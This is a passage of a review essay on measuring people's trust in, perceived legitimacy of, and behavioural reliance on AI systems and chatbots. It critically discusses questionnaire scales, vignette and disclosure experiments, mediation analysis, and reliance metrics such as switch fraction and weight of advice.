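The TIAS has no items about warmth or emotional support, because few people in 2000 looked to automated systems for either, but several newer scales do. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) introduced the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI) in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*. The index is based on a distinction from research on co-workers between affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds, and cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence. They wrote eight items, tested them on 800 simulated answers from GPT-4, and then surveyed 1,000 US respondents. The factor analyses used only the 521 respondents who had ever used a language model, split into groups of 260 and 261.

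De Duro and colleagues dropped two items and grouped the other six into two factors, "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs". The second name is misleading because that factor consists of ratings, not behaviour. Some of the items are also doubtful measures of trust. An enthusiast might agree with "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts", but so might someone who keeps getting bad answers. Agreement with "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" raises a person's trust score, although always keeping the last word is a sign of caution. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many people responded only to the first half of that sentence.

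The two-factor model fitted well (CFI = 0.995, RMSEA = 0.046), but the factors correlated at 0.94. At that level, two items with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72 if they belonged to the same factor and at 0.68 if they belonged to different ones, a difference that is hard to detect with 261 people. Some of the exploratory results had also suggested a single factor, and De Duro and colleagues chose two largely because of earlier theory. They add that the cognitive factor correlated with a measure of flexible thinking while the affective factor did not, but that correlation was only 0.07.

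Users of language models averaged 14.55 on a range from 6 to 30, compared with 7.42 for people who had never used one. This is some evidence that the questionnaire is valid, though part of the gap is inevitable because people who have never used a language model cannot spend much time improving prompts.

The Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS), which is the 22-item scale by Sun and colleagues, has dimensions that are easier to tell apart. An exploratory analysis of 1,546 people in China and the United States produced four factors, and a confirmatory analysis of another 1,426 supported them, with a CFI of 0.956 and an RMSEA of 0.055:

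- Affective trust, with items such as "AI is my close friend".
- Competence trust, with items such as "The AI is reliable".
- Benevolence and integrity, with items such as "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen".
- Perceived risk, with items such as "The AI is deceptive".

No two of these factors correlated above 0.67. Four of the five risk items come from the distrust half of the TIAS, so HAITS offers some further support for measuring distrust separately. The doubt about negative wording applies here too, though. Perceived risk was more closely related to competence trust (0.60) than to affective trust (0.27), so people's worries about AI seem to concern whether it works more than whether they feel close to it.

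HAITS scores correlated at 0.59 with how important people said generative AI was in their daily lives, and at 0.44 with how often they said they used it. Chinese and US respondents with the same underlying level of trust answered some items differently, so a difference between the two countries' average scores may not be a difference in trust.

Lai, Ran and colleagues developed a shorter scale in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026). They tried out 14 items on 127 people, revised them after 68 interviews with students and teachers at a high school, and then surveyed 934 adults. Ten items remained, in three groups: instrumental trust (what the tools can do), relational trust (whether they show care and warmth) and transparency-grounded trust. The three-factor model fit the data better than a one-factor model, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.967 against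 0.767.

The transparency items are a problem, however. In one of them, respondents say whether their trust in these tools would grow if the tools gave sources for their answers. A person who agrees is describing what would raise their trust, not how much trust they have. Suppose a sceptic averages 2 out of 5 for instrumental trust, 2 for relational trust and 5 for transparency. Their overall score, the average of the three, is 3, the same as for someone who chose the midpoint throughout. When Lai and colleagues analysed the three parts together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often. Lai and colleagues accept that these items may work differently from the others. Until someone rewrites the transparency items, the instrumental and relational scores are better measures of trust than the overall score.

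| Scale | Items | Factors | Respondents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIAS, tested by Scharowski and colleagues | 12 | Trust; distrust | 1,485 in the US | Trust in the situation shown, feelings, good and bad systems |
| Short TIAS, McGrath and colleagues | 3 | Trust only | 362 in the US, about half of whom used the short form | General trust in machines, intention to use, good and bad systems |
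| TILLMI, De Duro and colleagues | 6 | Closeness; "reliance" | 1,000 in the US, 521 of them users | Personality, flexible thinking, distress, users and non-users |
| HAITS, Sun and colleagues | 22 | Affective trust; competence trust; benevolence and integrity; perceived risk | 2,972 in China and the US | Reported use and importance of AI, AI literacy, acceptance of technology |
| Chinese public-trust scale, Lai and colleagues | 10 | Instrumental; relational; transparency-grounded | 934 in China | Reported use of AI, AI literacy |

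In every row of the table except the first two, the comparisons rely entirely on self-reports. The experiments with good and bad systems are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the difference that the scale was supposed to detect.

### How many kinds of trust people distinguish

Many questionnaires about AI measure ability, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer and colleagues proposed as three grounds for trusting a person, but respondents do not always distinguish between them. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) described a new chatbot to 403 US adults as either American or Chinese and asked them to rate it on an 11-item trust scale. The factors for benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so they shared about 93% of their variation. Liu and colleagues merged these two factors into "human-like trust" and kept competence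 separate as "functionality trust".

The newer scales show the same difficulty. In HAITS, benevolence and integrity form one factor. In the Chinese survey, the integrity items and most of the benevolence items grouped with competence, and Lai and colleagues removed them. People may see little difference between an AI that means well and one that is honest. They may also have had too little information to judge, at least in Liu and colleagues' study, where participants rated the chatbot before talking to it.

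Researchers have not agreed on how high a correlation must be before two factors should be merged. Liu and colleagues merged factors that correlated at 0.966, while De Duro and colleagues kept apart factors that correlated at 0.94. A more useful test is whether something can change one score without changing the other, as happened with human-like trust and functionality trust. When participants believed the chatbot was Chinese, their human-like trust was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, but their functionality trust was virtually the same. Averaging all 11 items would have made the difference smaller and hidden that it came from human-like trust.

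Even a scale with clearly separate factors cannot show whether trust is calibrated. An average of 5 out of 7 on the TIAS may be too high for one chatbot and too low for another, and no formula converts it into an expected rate of correct answers. Kohn and colleagues describe a scale for robots that avoids this problem by asking people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet a given criterion. If someone expected a chatbot to be right 90% of the time and it was right 70% of the time, a researcher could say that the person's trust was too high by 20 percentage points.

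## Measuring perceived legitimacy

Trust questionnaires rarely include items on whether people ought to be using a system. The woman with two medicines could give a chatbot the highest score on every item and still think that a pharmacist should be answering her question. Researchers need a separate measure of legitimacy to record that objection. Most of their ideas about what to measure come from research on companies, courts and the police.

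### Two accounts of legitimacy

Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy, each based on a different reason for accepting something. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when someone approves of medical chatbots because they save her a trip to the clinic. Moral legitimacy rests on a belief that the thing is right, as when someone approves of the chatbots because she thinks people without a doctor should be able to get advice. Cognitive legitimacy rests on finding the thing understandable or taking it for granted, as when a teenager asks a chatbot about rashes out of habit.

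A single rating of legitimacy would hide conflicts between one person's judgements. For example, a patient may be glad to be saved a trip but still object to a company making money from her worries. *Measuring individual legitimacy perceptions* describes a questionnaire that scores the three forms of legitimacy separately and gave consistent results across seven studies. However, it measures the perceived legitimacy of organisations, not of answers or decisions.

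The psychologist Tom Tyler's account of legitimacy comes from research on why people obey the law. *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (Tyler, 2006) describes legitimacy as a property of an authority, institution or social arrangement that leads people to believe it is appropriate, proper and just. As a result, they feel they ought to defer to its decisions and do so voluntarily. A driver who pays a fine because she thinks she ought to regards the court as legitimate, but one who pays only because she fears a larger fine may not. Levi, Sachs and Tyler call this sense of obligation value-based legitimacy and distinguish it from actual compliance, which they call behavioural legitimacy. Either can occur without the other, as with trust and reliance, because people sometimes obey rules they resent or break rules they respect.

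Tyler's account suits AI systems whose decisions bind people, such as a program that rejects insurance claims. It suits a chatbot's advice less well, because a user can ignore it without disobeying anyone. Suchman's account covers both cases, since people can judge whether a practice is proper even when nobody has to follow it.

### Legitimacy, trust, fairness and credibility

People who think a system legitimate will often also trust it, consider it fair and find its messages credible, meaning believable. But each of these judgements can occur without the other three:

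- Legitimacy: a driver may accept that a traffic court is the proper body to hear her case, while expecting it to decide badly, thinking that its rules favour people with lawyers, and disbelieving its finding that she was speeding.
- Trust: a student may count on a chatbot to write an essay that gets a good grade, while thinking that using it is cheating, that it is unfair to her classmates, and that the essay's argument is false.
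- Fairness: a program that picked job applicants at random would treat them all alike, but few people would think this a proper way to hire, expect it to find a good candidate, or believe a message saying that it had.
- Credibility: if a chatbot revealed a neighbour's diagnosis from stolen hospital records, a person might believe it, while thinking the disclosure improper and unfair to the neighbour, and expecting the chatbot to be just as careless with everyone else's secrets.

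*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) likewise treats legitimacy, unlike trustworthiness, as a comparison with social norms. The distinction is clear in theory but harder to measure with a questionnaire, because a respondent who likes a system may agree with every favourable statement about it.

### Experiments on algorithmic decisions

Much of the evidence on legitimacy comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge short descriptions whose details the researcher varies at random. If half of the descriptions mention a right of appeal, the difference in average ratings between the two halves estimates how much that right affects perceived legitimacy.

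Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, used this method in nine surveys of 384 to 538 US respondents each. In the vignettes, a computer program chose advertisements, songs, job applicants or insurance claims to pay, or decided whether to take down someone's video. Depending on the survey, a vignette might also include whether the outcome was good for the person, whether the program had based its decision partly on the person's race or the day of the week, and what safeguards the company had. Respondents then rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on an unnumbered slider, scored from −100 (strongly disagree) to +100 (strongly agree).

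Decisions with good outcomes had an average legitimacy rating of 33, and those with bad outcomes averaged −4. When the program had used race, the averages fell to −34 and −44, so respondents rated good outcomes that involved race as less legitimate than bad outcomes that didn't. A right to appeal to a review board raised the average for bad outcomes from −4 to 18 but made little difference for good ones. It raised ratings only slightly when the program had used race.

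Other safeguards helped less. In the survey that varied outcomes and safeguards but left out race and the day of the week, a right of appeal raised ratings by 8 points compared with only telling people that a computer had made the decision. A yearly independent audit raised them by 3 points, and an impact assessment of the system lowered them by 5. In the surveys that mentioned race or the day of the week, a right of appeal was not clearly better than notice alone.

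These ratings may not all have measured legitimacy. For advertisements and songs, a bad outcome lowered the average rating from 50 to −9, a much larger drop than for hiring and insurance (from 23 to −3). Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a program to get easy decisions right and penalise it when it does not. But a playlist of songs someone dislikes is a poor recommendation that does not clearly break a norm. Some respondents may have taken "legitimate" to mean "sensible" or "correct". Martin and Waldman used only one item, so they could not separate these meanings.

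In a 2020 experiment on the European Union, which Martin and Waldman cite, Starke and Lünich asked about three aspects of legitimacy separately. Input legitimacy is whether citizens have a say, throughput legitimacy is whether the process is sound, and output legitimacy is whether the results are good. The researchers had 572 members of a German online panel read about how the EU sets its annual budget. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI system decided alone, and in a third politicians chose from the system's suggestions. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending.

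Participants rated several statements from 1 to 5. One statement about input legitimacy was "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput legitimacy, they rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output legitimacy, they rated whether it would achieve goals such as protecting the environment. They also rated, as part of output legitimacy, whether they accepted, agreed with and were satisfied with the decision.

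The AI system alone scored lower than the politicians on every measure, by about 0.5 points for input legitimacy and 0.35 for both throughput legitimacy and approval of the decision. When politicians chose from the system's suggestions, input legitimacy was 0.26 points lower than for politicians alone, but the other scores were about the same. The budget was identical in all three versions, so the lower approval must have come from how participants thought the EU had arrived at the budget. An experimenter could use this design with a chatbot by giving everyone the same answer and changing only the account of who or what produced it.

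The throughput score is less helpful for separating legitimacy from fairness because it combines them. A participant who thought the process was perfectly fair but inappropriate for a democracy would have scored somewhere in the middle.

### Experiments on disclosing AI use

Researchers have often studied how people react when they learn that someone else has used generative AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

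Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the wording was softer, such as saying that AI had only done the proofreading or that a person had reviewed its work. Familiarity with AI did not prevent the drop either. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so hiding it was riskier for anyone who might get caught.

The percentages are hard to compare with other results because they depend on where a rating scale starts. A drop from 5 to 4 is 20% on a scale that runs from 1 to 7. If the scale ran from 0 to 6 instead, the same drop would be from 4 to 3, or 25%.

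These were ratings of a professor, a firm and a designer, so they do not show how much people trust AI's own work. A student might expect an AI system to grade more consistently than the professor and still think less of a professor who doesn't read the essays. The difference matters when applying the results to chatbots, which people usually use directly.

Schilke and Reimann had suggested that legitimacy might explain the loss of trust. Their 2026 article divided legitimacy into three more specific judgements about the person who uses AI, one for each of Suchman's forms. Typicality (whether the person works in the usual way) stands for cognitive legitimacy, commitment to the job for pragmatic legitimacy, and authenticity for moral legitimacy.

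To find out whether people think in these terms, the researchers asked 130 US adults to imagine that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate read a definition of each form of legitimacy and wrote how the acquaintance might have violated it. ChatGPT then scored their answers from 1 to 10 for concern about typicality, commitment and authenticity. Answers about cognitive legitimacy averaged 5.6 for typicality, those about pragmatic legitimacy 6.8 for commitment, and those about moral legitimacy 7.9 for authenticity. None of the other six averages was above 3.4.

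The definitions had practically given respondents the answers that make this look like a neat match. They described cognitive legitimacy as being "common practice", pragmatic legitimacy as doing one's job properly, and moral legitimacy as doing what is right and sincere. Someone who has to explain why a practice isn't common will naturally write that it is unusual. Schilke and Reimann accept that their prompts made the answers less spontaneous and suggest collecting unprompted reactions first. It is also unclear whether respondents were judging the disclosure or the use of ChatGPT. They were asked whether the manager's "disclosure" was appropriate, but many of the quoted answers criticise her for using ChatGPT, for example because she was no longer looking at all the candidates herself.

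In Schilke and Reimann's main experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Everyone then rated the director's typicality (e.g. "How typical are the managing director's work practices for this kind of setting?"), authenticity (e.g. "How authentic is the managing director?") and commitment to the job. To measure trust, the researchers asked, among other things, whether participants would be comfortable giving him a critical task without being able to monitor him.

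Trust averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 63% chance that a random person who did not see the disclosure would trust the director more than a random person who did. Because there were so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.8 points. Schilke and Reimann also report a replication with the same pattern.

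The scenario may exaggerate the effect. Many people would think it cold to dismiss someone with a letter from ChatGPT, but would object much less to using it for the holiday rota. The three ratings may also fail to capture legitimacy. A director who wrote every dismissal letter by hand would be untypical but not improper, and someone can be committed to a job while doing it dishonestly. Schilke and Reimann chose these ratings deliberately, because they think general legitimacy scales miss what bothers people in a particular setting. They could still have asked directly whether it was appropriate to write the letter with ChatGPT, and checked how closely the answers matched the three ratings.

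News organisations are a different case because they can explain why they used AI. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, showed 1,171 people news images that were either real photographs or AI-generated. AI images lowered trust in the news organisation and acceptance of AI in journalism, regardless of how the organisation disclosed them. But people responded better when it said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it had used AI to save money or gave only a simple disclaimer. Li and Lu propose that the reason affects how legitimate the practice seems, which then affects trust and acceptance.

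That interpretation is plausible, since the reason for making an image does not affect its accuracy. But the privacy explanation may also have made the newsroom seem kinder. Mayer and colleagues would count that as benevolence, a ground for trust unrelated to whether AI images are proper.

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2026) found that when people thought a news image was AI-generated, their demand for the news and their rating of the outlet's quality were each about 10 percentage points lower, even if the image was a real photograph.

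*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. It tested both political and lifestyle news, with low and high AI involvement. Only some disclosures lowered trust, and around two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed kind. Readers can therefore want a newsroom to disclose more about its use of AI and still trust its articles less when it does.

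If people object to AI because it is unusual, their objection should weaken as AI becomes common. Schilke and Reimann expect it to weaken, and add that people may stop considering their moral doubts once nothing prompts them to. According to a University of Arizona article, it is still unclear whether the loss of trust will fade. Results from the first years of ChatGPT may not hold in a workplace where everyone uses it, so researchers would need to repeat the same experiment over several years to find out.

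The experiments that measured legitimacy, or offered it as an explanation, asked people to judge quite different things:

| Experiments | Who or what people judged | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and Waldman | A company's algorithmic decision | Whether the decision is legitimate |
| Starke and Lünich | The EU's budget process and its result | Citizens' say, quality of the process, goals, approval |
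| The 13 experiments that Ober describes | People and firms that used AI | Trust |
| Schilke and Reimann | A manager who used ChatGPT | Typicality, commitment, authenticity, trust |
| Li and Lu | A news organisation and its use of AI | Legitimacy, trust, acceptance |

### Whether legitimacy explains trust

Schilke and Reimann support their explanation with mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through something in between. Take a simple chain in which disclosure lowers legitimacy and lower legitimacy reduces trust. The researcher first estimates *a*, the change in legitimacy ratings that disclosure causes. The next step is to estimate *b*, the difference in trust that goes with a one-point difference in legitimacy among people who saw the same version. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, and whatever remains is the direct effect, *c′*:

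total effect = *c′* + *a* × *b*

Suppose disclosure lowers perceived legitimacy by 1 point and its total effect on trust is −0.5 points. If people who rate legitimacy 1 point higher also rate trust 0.4 points higher, the indirect effect through legitimacy is −1 × 0.4 = −0.4 and the direct effect is −0.1. By this analysis, four-fifths of the drop in trust is due to the drop in legitimacy.

To check whether an indirect effect could be due to chance, researchers often use bootstrapping. They draw thousands of random samples from their participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and calculate *a* × *b* in each. If the middle 95% of the results are all on the same side of zero, they conclude that there is an indirect effect. Schilke and Reimann drew 5,000 samples. They found indirect effects of −0.37 through typicality, −0.52 through authenticity and −0.63 through commitment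 when they analysed each separately, and all three passed this test.

However, these figures add up to −1.52, while the total effect of disclosure on trust was −0.43, so the three ratings must overlap a great deal and the figures cannot be separate shares of the lost trust. The figure for commitment alone is larger than the total effect. If it is in the same units as the trust ratings, among people who thought the director equally committed, those who saw the disclosure trusted him about 0.2 points more. They may have given him credit for honesty, but with 94 participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

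Schilke and Reimann prefer a longer chain, in which disclosure makes the director's work seem less typical, this makes him seem less committed and less authentic, and trust falls as a result. When they put the ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity side by side, typicality had almost no separate link with trust, as they would expect if it affected trust only through the other two.

These results do not show that legitimacy causes trust. Schilke and Reimann chose at random who saw the disclosure, so they can conclude that it lowered each rating, but whether participants thought the director legitimate was not randomized. Those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, they may have been less upset about the dismissal, which could have raised their ratings of both legitimacy and trust.

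Trust could also influence perceived legitimacy. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 0.5 standard deviations, and people then rate the director's legitimacy mainly by how much they trust him, so that the two ratings correlate at 0.8 among people who saw the same version. Legitimacy then falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations, and *b* is 0.8. The indirect effect is −0.4 × 0.8 = −0.32, or 64% of the total effect. A researcher would conclude that most of disclosure's effect on trust passed through legitimacy, even though legitimacy had no influence on trust.

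Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their experiment cannot establish the causal order because they measured typicality, commitment and authenticity without manipulating them. The same limitation applies to any study that measures legitimacy and trust in the same questionnaire and infers a causal chain from the answers.

A better test would change legitimacy directly. All participants would read that the director had used ChatGPT, and half would also read that the staff had voted to allow it for such letters. If those who read about the vote trusted the director more, that would be better evidence that legitimacy affects trust. The researcher would also have to check that the vote had not changed participants' opinion of how well ChatGPT writes, since that could also raise trust.

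### Measures for a chatbot's answers

As of late 2026, no validated scale appears to exist for the perceived legitimacy of a language model's answers, though researchers have produced several for related judgements. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) introduces a measure of trust in health advice from AI. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* introduces one for the language model a person uses most, with eight dimensions that include truthfulness, safety and fairness. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) has ten items about how reliable people find a model's output, based on known ways models make things up. These scales don't measure legitimacy, because a user could rate a chatbot highly on all three and still believe it should not give medical advice.

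Perceived algorithmic authority comes closer to legitimacy in Tyler's sense. It is the extent to which people treat an algorithm's output as something they should accept because of its source. A survey could ask for agreement with "If a chatbot and I disagree about a drug interaction, I should accept its answer". However, "should" is ambiguous here. One respondent may agree because she thinks the chatbot is usually right, which is a reason to trust it, and another because she regards it as the proper source to settle the matter. As with epistemic authority, neither respondent's agreement shows that she would be right to defer to the chatbot.

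Message credibility is another concept close to perceived legitimacy, and it has the advantage of applying to a particular text. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate the credibility of science texts, some of them labelled as AI-generated. According to The Debrief, the labels made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. If people had simply considered AI an improper source and marked down its texts, credibility should have fallen for both kinds of text. Credibility ratings are therefore a poor substitute for asking about legitimacy.

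A measure of the perceived legitimacy of chatbot answers would have to make clear what people are judging. The woman with two medicines could rate separately whether a chatbot is a proper place to ask about drug interactions, whether this chatbot reached its answer in an acceptable way, and whether the company should be offering the service, since she might say yes to the first and no to the last. Researchers could test these items by varying one fact at a time in what they tell participants. If participants learned that the company had trained the chatbot on patients' records without their consent, legitimacy ratings should fall even among those who still expected its answers to be right. If they learned instead that it got one drug question in five wrong, their trust should fall. If their legitimacy ratings fell just as far, the items would probably be measuring trust.

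## Measuring reliance through behaviour

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it instead of asking about it. In most experiments, participants give an answer before they see any advice, which helps researchers distinguish reliance from coincidental agreement.

### The judge-advisor design

Researchers usually trace this method to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995), a study of advice between people. The person who decides is the judge, and whoever gives the advice is the advisor. Each question has three steps:

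1. The judge answers alone.
2. The judge sees the advice.
3. The judge gives a final answer, which may be the same as before.

Suppose a woman answers a yes-or-no question about two medicines before and after seeing a chatbot's answer. If she changes from no to yes after the chatbot says yes, she has probably relied on it. If all three answers are yes, the experimenter can't tell whether the advice affected her answer, although it may have made her more confident. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to record the first answer. Researchers can use it to estimate how well people would do if they combined their own knowledge with the AI's in the best possible way, and compare this with how well they actually do.

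In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and in 4 they saw the advice from the start. Some studies used both methods.

### Showing the advice from the start

In the simpler version, people see the question and the advice together and answer once. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the experimenter learns only whether the answer matches the advice, not whether anyone changed their mind.

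A control group that answers without AI can partly make up for this. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the calculation. Suppose 60% of the control group disagree with the AI's answer to a question, but only 30% of those who see the advice do. The advice has then halved disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%. This estimate describes the group and does not identify which people followed the advice.

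Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may make them rely on the AI less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray, and eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing them. Radiologists who saw the predictions from the start reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The gap was wider for less serious findings (76% against 65%) than for critical ones (67% against 65%). With so few radiologists, the overall difference could be due to chance.

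Other evidence is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who answered before seeing the advice accepted wrong advice less often, and another in which the order made no difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three techniques for interrupting automatic acceptance did not reduce the AI's influence.

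People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, or may have thought harder about the question. Either way, judge-advisor experiments could understate reliance in daily life, where people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) put more time between the two answers. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. After this gap, the experts were less likely to feel bound by their first answers, but their estimates could also have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI.

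### Agreement fraction and switch fraction

For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers often calculate two fractions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them as follows:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all final answers

switch fraction = answers switched to the AI's / answers that at first differed from the AI's

Suppose a person answers 100 questions and at first agrees with a chatbot on 80. She keeps those 80 answers and switches to the chatbot's answer on 5 of the other 20. Her agreement fraction is 85%, which looks like heavy reliance, but her switch fraction is only 25%. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) therefore treats switching as the stricter measure.

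The radiologists who gave their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's ended up agreeing with it on 89% of findings, but they changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that had at first differed from it. The AI flagged 11% of the possible findings, so a radiologist who marked every finding as absent without looking at the X-rays would also have agreed with it 89% of the time. A high agreement fraction is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless we know how often people would have agreed anyway.

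The switch fraction is imprecise when someone rarely disagrees with the AI. With only four disagreements, the score can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so one careless click can change it by 25 percentage points. Researchers also describe the fraction differently. Raees and Papangelis describe it as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. If that means all decisions, someone who made 20 decisions, disagreed with the AI on four and switched on one would score 5% rather than 25%.

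Both fractions also depend on how researchers present the advice. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from three AI systems. The average agreement fraction was 0.91 when all three systems agreed and 0.70 when they disagreed. The average switch fraction was 0.56 when the systems agreed and 0.28 when they disagreed. Neither fraction shows whether following the advice was a good idea, because that depends on whether the advice was correct.

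### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. Rosbach and colleagues credit the usual formula to Harvey and Fischer (1997):

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a cook thinks a chicken needs 40 minutes in the oven, a chatbot's answer is 80 minutes, and the cook settles on 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, because the cook moved three-quarters of the way to the chatbot's answer. A weight of 0 means no change and a weight of 1 means full adoption. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) notes that a final answer close to the advice is not enough to show reliance. If the cook had started at 70 minutes and stayed there, the weight would be 0.

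*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how to interpret this weight if people average the two estimates according to how precise they think each one is. A weight of *w* then means that they treat the advice as *w* / (1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. The cook's weight of 0.75 means that the cook treats the advice as three times as precise (0.75 / 0.25).

People usually give advice less weight than this. Schultze (2019) notes that people tend to give too much weight to their own first opinion, and Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 in earlier research. They also cite a study of family doctors who assessed cancer risk with AI, where the average was 0.54. Very different behaviour can produce the same average. It is 0.3 if everyone moves 30% of the way to the advice, but also if three people in ten adopt the advice completely and the other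 seven ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) avoids this problem by reporting separately how often people changed their answers and how far they moved when they did.

According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement. So if one chatbot's estimates happen to be closer than another's to what people already think, its advice may get a higher average weight for that reason alone.

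The formula gives no result when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero. When the two are close, small changes in the estimate can produce large weights. A cook who starts at 79 minutes, sees advice of 80 and chooses 83 has a weight of 4. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) leaves out cases in which the advice is within 0.15 of the first prediction.

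A weight above 1 means that the person went past the advice, and a weight below 0 means that they moved away from it. Many researchers clip these values, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping can distort the average and hide how strongly the advice affected people. They also describe an alternative that always lies between 0 and 1:

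|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. For a first estimate of 40 minutes and advice of 80, the three versions give these results:

| Final answer | Weight of advice | Clipped weight | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
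| 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The alternative gives a cook who moves from 40 to 20 minutes the same score as one who moves to 50, although only the second moved towards the advice. It seems better to report the unclipped weights and how many fall outside the range. A cook who chooses 100 minutes may have believed the chatbot and added time to be safe.

### Why chatbot answers are harder to score

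All these measures work best when the AI gives one short answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that conversations with language models rarely work this way. A user may ask several questions, and the replies may shape how she thinks about a problem before she has an opinion that a researcher could record. If someone choosing between two jobs accepts a chatbot's argument for one but takes the other, it is unclear whether that person relied on the chatbot.

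Long answers can also be partly right. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Each reply was about 200 words, with one paragraph for each of three parts of the decision. Two of the three replies each participant saw contained a paragraph that broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing a two-week wait when the lock had to be working within a week. Participants could accept a reply as it was, or select paragraphs and write what they wanted changed.

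Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. The other half accepted 39% of the faulty replies in full but left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 57%. So for about 18% of the faulty replies, they asked for a change to a different paragraph and either missed the error or let it stand. A researcher who recorded only whether people accepted the whole reply would have counted these cases as rejections of a faulty answer.

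People might request a change as a matter of taste, so Zheng and colleagues did not count every request as caution, or every acceptance as over-reliance. They read the requests and found that, without the assistant's questions, participants had correctly named the broken requirement in 38% of the faulty replies. Among all participants, those who later reported noticing an error had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Some may have decided the requirement did not matter much, or may have remembered noticing more than they did.

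### Checking, editing and delegating

Researchers can also record how people review a reply before they use it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants who had answered the assistant's questions reviewed its replies for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted more of the faulty replies in full (52% against 39%). Their shorter review times may partly reflect that they had received replies that matched their preferences, which left them less to think about.

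Opening sources is another sign of checking, though a person can open a source without reading it. In this experiment, even reading the sources carefully would not have revealed the error, because the faulty paragraphs reported them accurately. Participants had to compare the reply with the requirements to find it. Counting source openings is more informative when the errors are factual claims that the sources contradict.

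Follow-up questions are just as hard to interpret, because a user who asks many of them may be suspicious or may want to know more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants tended to ask more follow-up questions and spend more time when the AI was right than when it was wrong. One possible reason is that the correct answers seemed wrong to them.

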